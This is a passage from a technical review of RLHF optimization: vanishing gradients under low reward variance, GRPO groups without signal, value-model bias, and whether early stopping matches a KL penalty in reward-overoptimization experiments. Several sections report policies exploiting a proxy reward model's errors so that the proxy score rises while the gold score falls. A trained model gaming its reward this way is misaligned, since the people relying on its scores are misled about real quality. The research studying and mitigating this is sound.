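In the two-response case, the reward's standard deviation under the policy is s = Δ√(p(1 − p)), so the slope of J at the start is s²/Δ. The gradient is therefore almost zero on a prompt where nearly all the policy's responses get the same reward.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. For any prompt, the gradient of the expected reward has a norm of at most

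6 L γ s^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's logits react to its parameters. The bound doesn't involve the average reward, so the gradient can vanish whether the responses are all good or all bad. It applies to PPO at the start of every iteration, and a related bound covers the later steps on the same batch. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of a run, because its own gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference.

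Razin and colleagues checked how common such prompts are in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. They estimated the spread of rewards from ten responses per prompt. Three datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (descriptions of tables) and CommonGen. On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the pretrained model often just continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its responses were about equally bad.

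PPO changed rewards less on these prompts than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the size of its reward change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more low-spread prompts.

Poor exploration could also explain this pattern, since a model that never produces a good answer can't learn from one. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues ran experiments on classification tasks with only a few possible outputs, where they could calculate the exact gradient from the reward of every label. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward on these examples in a reasonable time. It succeeded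 when the rewarded label was in the original set, and supervised fine-tuning quickly succeeded on both kinds of example. These results held for three combinations of network and dataset, and they show that weak gradients alone can stall training.

They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning takes time at least proportional to 1/s² to make the correct label the most likely one, while supervised fine-tuning takes time of order log(1/s). The two-response table shows the same pattern, because s² is roughly proportional to p when p is small.

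Simple changes to PPO didn't fix the problem. On NarrativeQA, default PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10, and higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses all gave lower rewards. A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's gradient by the same factor, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing to the update. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't correct this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's separately.

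Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. A shorter version, with 40% of the steps and labels for 1% of the inputs, achieved 96% of the full version's reward. Since the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy, this stage both speeds up the approach to the optimum and replaces π* with a different optimum, whose typical responses the policy already gives fairly often.

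### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to the full objective J and to reward models trained on human preferences, which the GRUE experiments didn't use. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is computed under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. The result holds for any measure of reward, including the gold reward, the score that an experiment treats as the truth.

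A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, so it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues proved that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

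This was tested by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using a strong existing reward model as the gold reward. Five other reward models were trained to imitate it, and a sixth was made by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. After one epoch, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in its own score and 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imitations even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

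The exact correlations mean little because there were so few reward models, and one of them was built to have low variance. The advantage of high variance also didn't last. In longer runs with the imitations, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Squeezing the rewards together at a fixed β moves π* closer to the reference, as raising β does. A slow rise in reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the path to π* remains. The optimum stays where it was only if β shrinks along with the rewards, and in that case training takes longer to reach it.

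Reward variance also depends on the policy. In a second set of experiments with several Pythia and Llama models, different starting models reached the highest gold reward with different reward models. A team can't judge from the reward model alone how quickly training will progress.

### An earlier dispute in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had argued about similar problems before RLHF became common. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that reinforcement learning mostly made already likely words more likely, which they called the peakiness effect.

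One simulation used next-token probabilities from a real translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. One target token had a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens had a reward of 1, and all others had 0. Within 100,000 steps of REINFORCE, the target became the most likely token only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the correct token wasn't in first place, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

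They then trained the translation model itself. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. It rose to 30.72 when they replaced the reward with a constant of 1, so the reward seemed to make no difference.

A constant reward can sharpen a distribution because most updates favor the tokens that are already likely. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and every sampled token earns a reward of 1. The model samples this token 90% of the time, and the update then raises its logit by 0.1 times the step size. The other 10% of the time, the update lowers its logit by 0.9 times the step size. The average change is zero, but after only one or two samples in a given context, the likely token's logit has usually risen. PPO subtracts a value estimate from the reward, so a constant reward gives advantages close to zero and this drift mostly disappears.

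Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the tests under more conditions and reached a different conclusion. When they trained on the same kind of text the model had already learned from, the best method gained only about 0.5 BLEU. When they adapted a model to a new kind of text, policy gradients raised BLEU by up to 4.5 points, and a method that compares several samples per sentence raised it by 6.7. A constant reward gained only 0.09 on average, even with a lower learning rate. Training with a higher sampling temperature also moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, so low-ranked tokens can rise.

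Kiegeland and Kreutzer make the better case on whether rewards matter, because the constant reward failed in the setting where there was most to learn. But they agree that these methods would fail from a random starting model, which would never sample a translation with any reward. Supervised fine-tuning on the new texts reached a higher BLEU score (29.4) than the best reinforcement learning run (27.1), so the network could represent a better policy than the ones reinforcement learning found. The two papers are compatible if learning depends on how often the starting model already produces good translations.

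### Responses that don't appear in the samples

The equations so far use exact gradients, but PPO estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses. If a response has probability p, the chance that it is missing from n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The best response in the toy case starts at 1%, so with eight samples per prompt, about as many as InstructGPT had, it would be missing 92% of the time.

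An update does not directly push the probability of an unsampled response up or down, however probable that response is under the optimum. Suppose the eight samples contain the first toy response seven times and the second once. Relative to the group's average reward, the first has an advantage of −0.125 and the second +0.875. The update lowers the first logit, raises the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged, so the third response, which is the best, becomes less likely relative to the second-best.

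Averaged over many runs, the first on-policy step still follows the exact gradient, because the rare sample that contains the better response gives it a large push. In a single run with p = 0.001 and eight responses per prompt, 99.2% of prompts get no direct push towards the better response, and the other 0.8% get one much larger than average. A small learning rate then limits how much the policy can gain from that one sample.

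The probability of a response can change even if the response is never sampled. When training lowers the probability of the sampled responses, the probability they lose goes to the unsampled ones. Training on other prompts can also raise the probability of an unsampled response, though this works better for general features such as tone or format than for something specific to one prompt, such as the key idea of a proof.

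Deliberately sampling unfamiliar responses can help in theory. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that encourages this by estimating uncertain rewards optimistically. Its total shortfall on the KL-regularized objective grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Standard PPO has no such mechanism and learns only from the responses its current policy produces.

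### Groups of responses with identical rewards

Responses that are never sampled are easiest to notice in reasoning RL with right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, so if all of them are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the clipped surrogate then has no gradient and that only a separate KL penalty, if there is one, acts on the policy.

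A group of G responses is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of a correct answer. With eight responses, that is 0.8% of groups at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. All-correct groups matter little for the objective gap, since the policy already earns nearly the maximum reward on those prompts. All-wrong groups can occur on prompts where the gap is large. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and a 1% success rate, the optimal policy solves the problem 99.6% of the time, but most groups give no information about how to reach that rate.

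*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows the extreme case with 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. During GRPO training on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates.

GRPO partly compensates for weak gradients by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with k correct responses out of G, the step size is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. In a very large group this equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct response. In the two-response case, progress at p = 0.001 is then about 16 times slower than at p = 0.5, whereas without the division it would be 250 times slower. A group of eight loses most of this benefit because it rarely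 contains a correct response. At p = 0.001, its average step is about a twelfth of a very large group's. By the paper's formula, it would take about 1,250 responses per prompt to come within 10% of the large-group step.

The share of groups without a signal can change during training. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports an average of 42% for an agent trained in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The share varied between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next and slowly fell as the agent began to succeed on tasks it had always failed.

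*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with only wrong answers and relative performance across checkpoints. A weaker model will also fail more problems completely, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal caused the poor performance.

*DAPO* discards uninformative groups and samples more prompts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this still requires generating full responses for every discarded prompt, and proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty first. Both approaches use training compute more efficiently, but neither lets the policy learn from a problem it never solves, so on those problems it can stay as far from π* as before.

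A lack of signal also doesn't explain every case of slow learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. Hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. Every one of the 156 contributed to at least one update across the five runs, and 35 of them had at least as many updates as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation gave hard prompts about 17% more weight than easy ones, so it didn't put them at a disadvantage. The experiment didn't store the responses, so it can't show whether the correct ones contained anything the policy could learn from.

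### Errors in the value model

PPO compares rewards with its value model's predictions instead of a group average. If those predictions are wrong, the policy can get a strong gradient that points in the wrong direction.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, 2025) found this problem when they trained a model to write long solutions to math problems. With common settings, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell. They traced the collapse to two errors.

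One bias in the advantage estimates came from starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished responses, and they tend to give lower scores to unfinished ones. The predicted value therefore rises as a response gets longer, even when the policy's choices are no better than usual. Each rise produces a positive temporal-difference error. Early tokens have more of these errors ahead of them, so they get higher advantages than later tokens, and the policy learns to write shorter responses.

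The other error arises because the final reward has little direct effect on the value model's targets for early tokens. With λ = 0.95, the reward's direct weight shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so it is about 0.6% at 100 tokens from the end and practically zero at 1,000. Information about the reward has to reach earlier tokens through the value model's own predictions, which are unreliable early in training.

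Yuan and colleagues corrected the first error by training the value model on responses from a fixed policy before PPO began. To correct the second, they set λ to 1 for the value model but kept it lower for the policy. Together, these changes raised the score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0. Both runs used PPO, so most of the first run's shortfall came from its value estimates.

These errors can also change where training stops. At π*, all the advantages are zero only if the value model's predictions are correct. Otherwise, PPO may push the policy away from the optimum even if it starts there. When the policy's λ is below 1, its advantages include predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions don't generally cancel out. The resulting bias conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' argument that giving the policy a different λ from the value model adds none. Setting λ to 1 for both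 the policy and the value model would remove this bias but make the gradients noisier.

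## Whether early stopping does the same work as a KL penalty

A run that stops short of π* might still end at the exact optimum for a larger β. Stopping early would then be equivalent to a stronger KL penalty, and a team that set a training budget would in effect be setting β. Experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) seem to support this. The equivalence is exact for the natural policy gradient, but PPO doesn't follow that gradient.

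### When stopping equals a penalty

Treat a whole response as one action, give the policy a separate logit for every response, and train from π_ref with no penalty. The ordinary gradient raises each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. The natural policy gradient measures step size by the change in the output distribution, which removes the factor of probability, so each logit rises at a rate equal to the advantage alone. In continuous time,

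d/dt log π_t(y) = r(y) − E_π_t[r]

The average reward is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared:

d/dt log [ π_t(y) / π_t(y′) ] = r(y) − r(y′)

The right-hand side never changes. After time t, the log-odds between the two responses have therefore risen by t times their difference in reward, which means that

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/t.

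In the toy case, the unpenalized policy at t = 1 is (0.739, 0.201, 0.061), which is the optimum for β = 1. At t = 2 it is (0.426, 0.315, 0.259), the optimum for β = 0.5, and at t = 4 it is (0.025, 0.138, 0.837), the optimum for β = 0.25. The steps can be large, because k natural-gradient steps of size η lead to exactly the same policy as continuous training for time kη.

Adding a penalty changes the speed of training but not the path, so choosing β and choosing when to stop both pick a point on the same curve. With the penalty, each log-odds approaches its final value exponentially, and at time t the policy is the optimum for a coefficient of β/(1 − e^(−βt)). With β = 0.5, the penalized policy at t = 2 is the optimum for 0.79, and it approaches the optimum for 0.5 without passing it. The unpenalized policy passes through that optimum at t = 2 and continues towards collapse.

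### Problems with several steps

This proof applies to a chatbot's answer, where the policy chooses every token, but not to an agent that calls tools, because the tools' replies come from outside the policy. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) defines the objective for such an agent as the final reward minus a KL penalty summed over all rounds. With a single round, the solution is the familiar π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. With several rounds and unpredictable replies, the policy can't simply reweight whole transcripts in this way, because it can't make a tool more likely to return a high-reward reply to a given call.

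Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version of the equivalence for sequential problems. In their setting, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ below 1 for each step. Their penalty D(π, π₀) is the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀ in each state, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits. The natural gradient changes the policy at the rate

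d/dt π_t(a|s) = A(s,a) π_t(a|s) / (1 − γ)

where A(s,a) is the advantage of action a in state s. Müller and Cayci show that at every time t, the resulting policy is the one that maximizes

R(π) − (1/t) D(π, π₀)

where R is the discounted reward.

The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, and the penalty comes from a convex function of them. At the penalized optimum, the gradient of that function differs from its starting value by t times the reward of each state and action, in every direction the environment's rules allow. Natural-gradient training changes this gradient at a constant rate equal to the reward, so after time t it has changed by the same amount. The log-odds played the role of this gradient in the single-step proof.

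The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, and continuous training. The probability of each action in each state must be separately adjustable, and the starting policy must give every action some probability. Every policy that does so must also visit every state with positive probability. Like the earlier results on tabular policies, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model, whose probabilities can't be adjusted separately. RLHF programs also often don't discount rewards within a response.

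Müller and Cayci also show that if several policies tie for the highest reward, unpenalized natural-gradient training converges to the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by D. The result therefore depends on the starting point even after unlimited training. The shortfall in reward eventually shrinks exponentially with time, whereas with ordinary unpenalized gradients it shrinks as 1/t.

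Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, notes that when the penalty coefficient β is large, maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to taking one natural-gradient step from the reference with learning rate 1/β, with an error of order 1/β². An ordinary gradient step goes in a different direction, so methods can disagree with the penalized optimum even this close to the reference.

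### Ordinary gradients take another path

In the toy case, the second and third responses have rewards 1 and 2 units higher than the first. Every exact optimum therefore raises their log-odds against the first response in the ratio 1 to 2. The first ordinary gradient step, with a step size of 1, raises them by about 0.179 and 0.118. The third response gains less because it starts out rare.

If training continues without a penalty and stops when the KL from the reference reaches 0.917 nats, its value at the optimum for β = 0.5, the policy is about (0.346, 0.631, 0.023). This policy gives the best response 2% of the time, compared with 26% at the optimum, and its mean reward is 0.677 instead of 0.832.

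A penalized run with ordinary gradients also starts in the wrong direction, but given enough steps it ends at π*, because with exact gradients it can't settle anywhere else. Early stopping at the same KL then gives a different policy with lower reward. Any other policy with the same KL as π* must have lower reward, because otherwise its J would be at least as high as that of π*, and π* is the only maximizer of J.

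Stopping also affects prompts unevenly. Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, and the better response earns 1 more unit of reward. The reference model gives the better response a probability of 10% on the first prompt and 1% on the second. Ordinary gradient training without a penalty takes 6.6 units of time to raise the first probability to 50%. In that time, the second rises only to 1.15%.

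With only two responses, any policy that has moved towards the better one is exactly optimal for some β. The stopped policy is optimal for β = 0.46 on the first prompt and for β = 7.1 on the second. An actual KL penalty with β = 0.46 would have raised the probability of the second prompt's better response to 8.3%. Stopping acted like a penalty about 16 times as strong on the second prompt, where the better response was rare, as on the first. The natural gradient would have given both prompts the same effective β.

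### Where PPO with Adam falls

PPO has some features of the natural gradient. If each PPO iteration exactly maximized the reward minus 1/η times the KL from π_old, it would act like a training stage with a reference reset. After k iterations the policy would be π_ref exp(kηr), normalized, which is on the path of exact optima. Ollivier points out that PPO similarly limits the change from the current policy, but not directly through a KL penalty.

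*KLip-PPO* (2026) examines this difference on simulated control tasks by treating clipping as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is just large enough to cancel the sample's gradient when clipping would remove it, and zero otherwise. It was zero for most samples, although on the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, clipping affected more than half of each batch. In the RLHF runs that Ahmadian and colleagues measured, PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss, so the equivalent penalty would nearly always be zero and couldn't do much to turn ordinary gradient steps into natural gradient steps.

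Adam also changes the direction of the steps. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. If the toy policy's three logits were the parameters and the gradients were exact, the first step would lower the first logit by the learning rate and raise the other two by the same amount, so both log-odds would rise equally. This 1 to 1 ratio lies between the natural gradient's 1 to 2 and the ordinary gradient's 1 to 0.66.

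The table compares policies that move in these ways, without a penalty, until they are 0.917 nats from the reference. The gap is measured at β = 0.5.

| Training steps | Probabilities | Mean reward | KL to optimum | Objective gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.832 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal change to every logit | 0.339, 0.595, 0.066 | 0.727 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.346, 0.631, 0.023 | 0.677 | 0.309 | 0.155 |

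Sampling noise weakens even this advantage. If each update used one sampled response, the typical size of a rare response's gradient would come mostly from the few updates in which it appeared. Adam would divide by this large number, and by a rough calculation the average ratio would again be 1 to 0.66, no better than with the ordinary gradient. These toy ratios don't carry over directly to a real network, where the logits depend on shared parameters, but they suggest that PPO with Adam can be much closer to the ordinary gradient than to the natural one.

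With Adam, training time also no longer determines β. On the natural-gradient path, doubling every reward doubles the change in log-odds by a given time. But Gao and colleagues note that Adam's steps don't depend on the scale of the loss, so an unpenalized run takes roughly the same steps whether or not the rewards are doubled. A team therefore can't work out which β a stopped run corresponds to from the number of steps alone, even if the run ended at an exact optimum.

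*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a series of KL-regularized steps in which each new policy may miss its exact target by a small KL divergence. It gives conditions on the number of steps and the size of these errors under which the final policy earns nearly as much reward as a chosen comparison policy. The permitted error depends on how well the base model covers the comparison policy, meaning how much probability it gives to the responses that policy would produce.

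### Gao and colleagues' experiments

Gao and colleagues studied when optimizing a learned reward stops improving true quality. Because human judgments are expensive to collect, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward, which stood in for true quality. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized policies based on GPT-3 against the proxies with PPO and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

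Most of the runs had no KL penalty. As a policy moved away from its starting model, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), the gold reward followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues caution that it probably fails close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

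Gao and colleagues fixed the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each and varied the KL coefficient. The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A stronger penalty made both KL and gold reward level off, with gold reward at about the value that a run without a penalty reached at the same KL. They therefore describe the penalty's effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping".

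At the same KL, penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but an equal gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

They used mostly default PPO settings and warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also point out that PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of KL from the starting model, even without a KL penalty. They didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

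In the same runs, PPO probably came close to balancing reward and penalty when the penalty was stronger, since the KL stopped growing during training. The KL was still rising at the end of the runs with weaker penalties. This difference fits the earlier estimate for large RLHF runs with very small coefficients.

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which indicates that the policy moved steadily in one direction. KL is proportional to the square of a small change, so steady movement produces quadratic growth. If the steps had been mostly random, KL would have grown in proportion to their number. KL also grows quadratically at first along the natural-gradient path, where it is about t²s²/2 after time t and s is the standard deviation of the reward. But other steady paths show the same pattern, so the observed growth can't establish that the policy followed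 the natural-gradient path.

### Equal gold scores, different policies

Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading applies to the optimum of a penalized objective. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues extend it to policies trained without a penalty, arguing that varying the penalty and varying the KL were equivalent in their experiments. They use this extension to support a hypothesis about model size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. If training amounts to Bayesian updating from the starting model, a larger policy might simply be a better prior.

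But the proxy rewards are evidence against this extension. For a given proxy and reference, each KL value below the limit has exactly one exact optimum, which has the highest average proxy reward possible at that KL. Since the penalized policies had more proxy reward than the unpenalized ones at the same KL, the unpenalized ones weren't exact optima. The penalized ones may have been exact optima or may only have been closer to them.

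Readers raised a similar objection in online comments on the paper. The proxy curves show that a penalty and early stopping produce different policies, which the gold model happens to score equally, so the gold curves alone could make the policies look about the same. An author replied that the claim rested only on the overlap of the gold curves. The author had no data on how far a penalized policy was from an early-stopped one at the same KL, which would have tested the claim directly.

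The toy case shows how such a coincidence can arise. If its rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are proxy scores and the gold scores are 0, 1 and 1.34, the proxy overrates the best response. The exact optimum and the policy that ordinary gradients reach at the same KL then both have a gold score of 0.66. The optimum has a proxy score of 0.83 and gives the third response 26% of the time, while the other policy has a proxy score of 0.68 and gives it 2% of the time. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern of equal gold scores, unequal proxy scores and quite different policies.

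Whether the penalty or early stopping gives better results therefore depends on the quality of the rare responses that only the optimum makes common. In the toy case, the penalized policy is better if the third response's gold score is above 1.34, and the stopped policy is better if the score is below that, because early stopping exploits the proxy's mistake less. The two policies would tie only by coincidence here, but a tie could happen more easily in a large model, for example if the extra responses that the penalty promotes were, on average, no better than those they replaced.

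The commenters also suggested that early stopping could match a KL penalty only when the proxy was poor enough that the penalty's extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. A large proxy trained on plenty of data would be nearly the same as the gold model, so higher proxy reward at the same KL would also mean higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with only one size of proxy, so their experiment doesn't test this.

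A run with a strong penalty takes many more steps to reach a given KL, and the author who replied guessed instead that the policy might use those steps to exploit the proxy's errors. On this account, too, the difference would disappear with a good enough reward model. The author also said that other hyperparameters had sometimes given a different result, although the same pattern had appeared in other environments.

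### Evidence since 2022

It is hard to find later work that directly repeats the penalty experiment by comparing penalized and early-stopped PPO policies at the same KL, though several papers test related claims.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the general set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They optimized by choosing the best of many samples or by tilting the reference policy's distribution directly, so no training run could stop early. They found that the gold reward grows roughly with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller.

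In their theory, a policy's KL from the reference limits its gain in gold reward but doesn't determine it. If the gold rewards of different responses are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL of K can gain more than σ√(2K) over the reference. A policy with the same KL may gain much less if its changes do little to raise the gold reward. The theory can also be used to estimate how much KL to allow for a given amount of data, but not to choose between a penalty and a stopping rule for enforcing that limit.

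Direct alignment algorithms, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, give similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also describes how win rates change with KL for these methods. But adding a correction for response length to the objective changed that relation. A formula can therefore fit several kinds of training even though the same KL yields a different quality in each.

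The strongest contrary evidence comes from reference resets. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They used a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, which makes it plain REINFORCE with a group average as the baseline. Some runs kept the KL penalty's original reference, while others replaced it with the current policy at regular intervals.

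When Ackermann and colleagues plotted the gold score of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model against its KL from the starting model, resets did better than every fixed β they tried, so gold reward didn't depend on KL alone in these runs. If every stage had converged, resets would have moved the optimum just as a smaller β does, as calculated earlier, and a weaker fixed penalty should have worked as well. At least some of the policies therefore weren't at the exact optima that the calculation assumes.

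The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the late part of each stage. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's own responses. They argue that the policy has moved to a flatter region, where a small change in its parameters lowers the reward only slightly, and that sharp peaks in a learned reward are often errors. On this view, a rule that stops training as soon as the reward levels off would miss the benefit of continuing.

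Their theory assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which language models don't have, so the support for this explanation is mainly experimental. The comparison is between resets and fixed penalties, and it includes no unpenalized run stopped at the same KL. The results contradict the idea that KL determines gold reward, but they don't directly test Gao and colleagues' comparison.

Another experiment by the same group comes closer. They trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, stopped each run early according to its win rate during training, and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the models' answers with reference answers.

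| Model | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty, stopped early | KL penalty, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points, as the last two columns show, which suggests that early stopping can't do everything a penalty does. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for the best penalty strength for each model size, and unpenalized runs have no such setting to tune. They repeated the whole pipeline only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also didn't match the policies by KL, so the penalized runs may simply have ended at a better distance from the reference.

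Comparisons between other algorithms are less informative. In the noisy plots by Brown and colleagues, PPO and the alternative algorithm had very similar reward-model scores at a given KL. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports higher reward at lower KL for a method that penalizes distance from a mixture of the starting policy, π_ref, and the current one. But for that method, the plot shows KL from the mixture, which moves with the policy. A policy can stay close to the mixture while moving far from π_ref, so the comparison doesn't establish that the method earned more reward at the same distance from π_ref.

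## What happens without a penalty and with longer training

Trained policies should drift away from the reference without the KL penalty if the penalty is what keeps them close, and with longer training if short training budgets are the cause. Researchers have tried both changes, but mostly to study memory use, forgetting or accuracy, so they often don't report the KL divergence needed to test these explanations.

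### Drift without the penalty

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* used PPO to train LLaMA 7B, an open model, to follow instructions. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices had about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. The KL coefficient β was 0.02, and each batch had 256 responses. Other language models, standing in for human annotators, compared the trained model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

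| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.0% |
| 100 steps of PPO, standard KL penalty | 46.7% |
| 100 steps of PPO, negative penalty values set to zero | 47.5% |
| 100 steps of PPO, no penalty | 48.2% |

Removing the penalty did not lower the win rate, but it let the policy drift further from the reference. Even in a short run of 180 steps, or about 46,000 responses, the unpenalized policy ended with about six times the KL from the reference of the policy trained with the standard penalty.

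The KL was still rising in every configuration, including those with a penalty. A policy that had reached π* would have stayed there, so the penalty was slowing policies that hadn't yet reached the optimum. The penalty can slow a policy long before it balances the reward, because it changes the advantages from the second batch onwards.

Win rates were highest at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer) and fell at higher divergences. In another configuration, the researchers reversed the penalty's sign, so that training rewarded divergence. Above about 0.16 nats per token, the reward leveled off or fell. The unpenalized policy wrote longer biographies than the one with the standard penalty (218 tokens versus 171), and a slightly smaller share of the facts in them was correct (38.4% versus 39.4%).

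LoRA may itself have held the policy back, since most weights couldn't change. The researchers suspected this but lacked the hardware to repeat the comparison with full fine-tuning.

*DAPO* shows that RL on reasoning problems with checkable answers can succeed without a KL penalty. But it has no comparison run with the penalty, so its gains don't show how much further the policy moved without it.

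### Forgetting with and without the penalty

A policy that moves far while learning one task may get worse at others, so forgetting is an indirect sign of drift. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: instruction following, general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that uses given numbers to reach a target. They tested each model on tasks it hadn't trained on.

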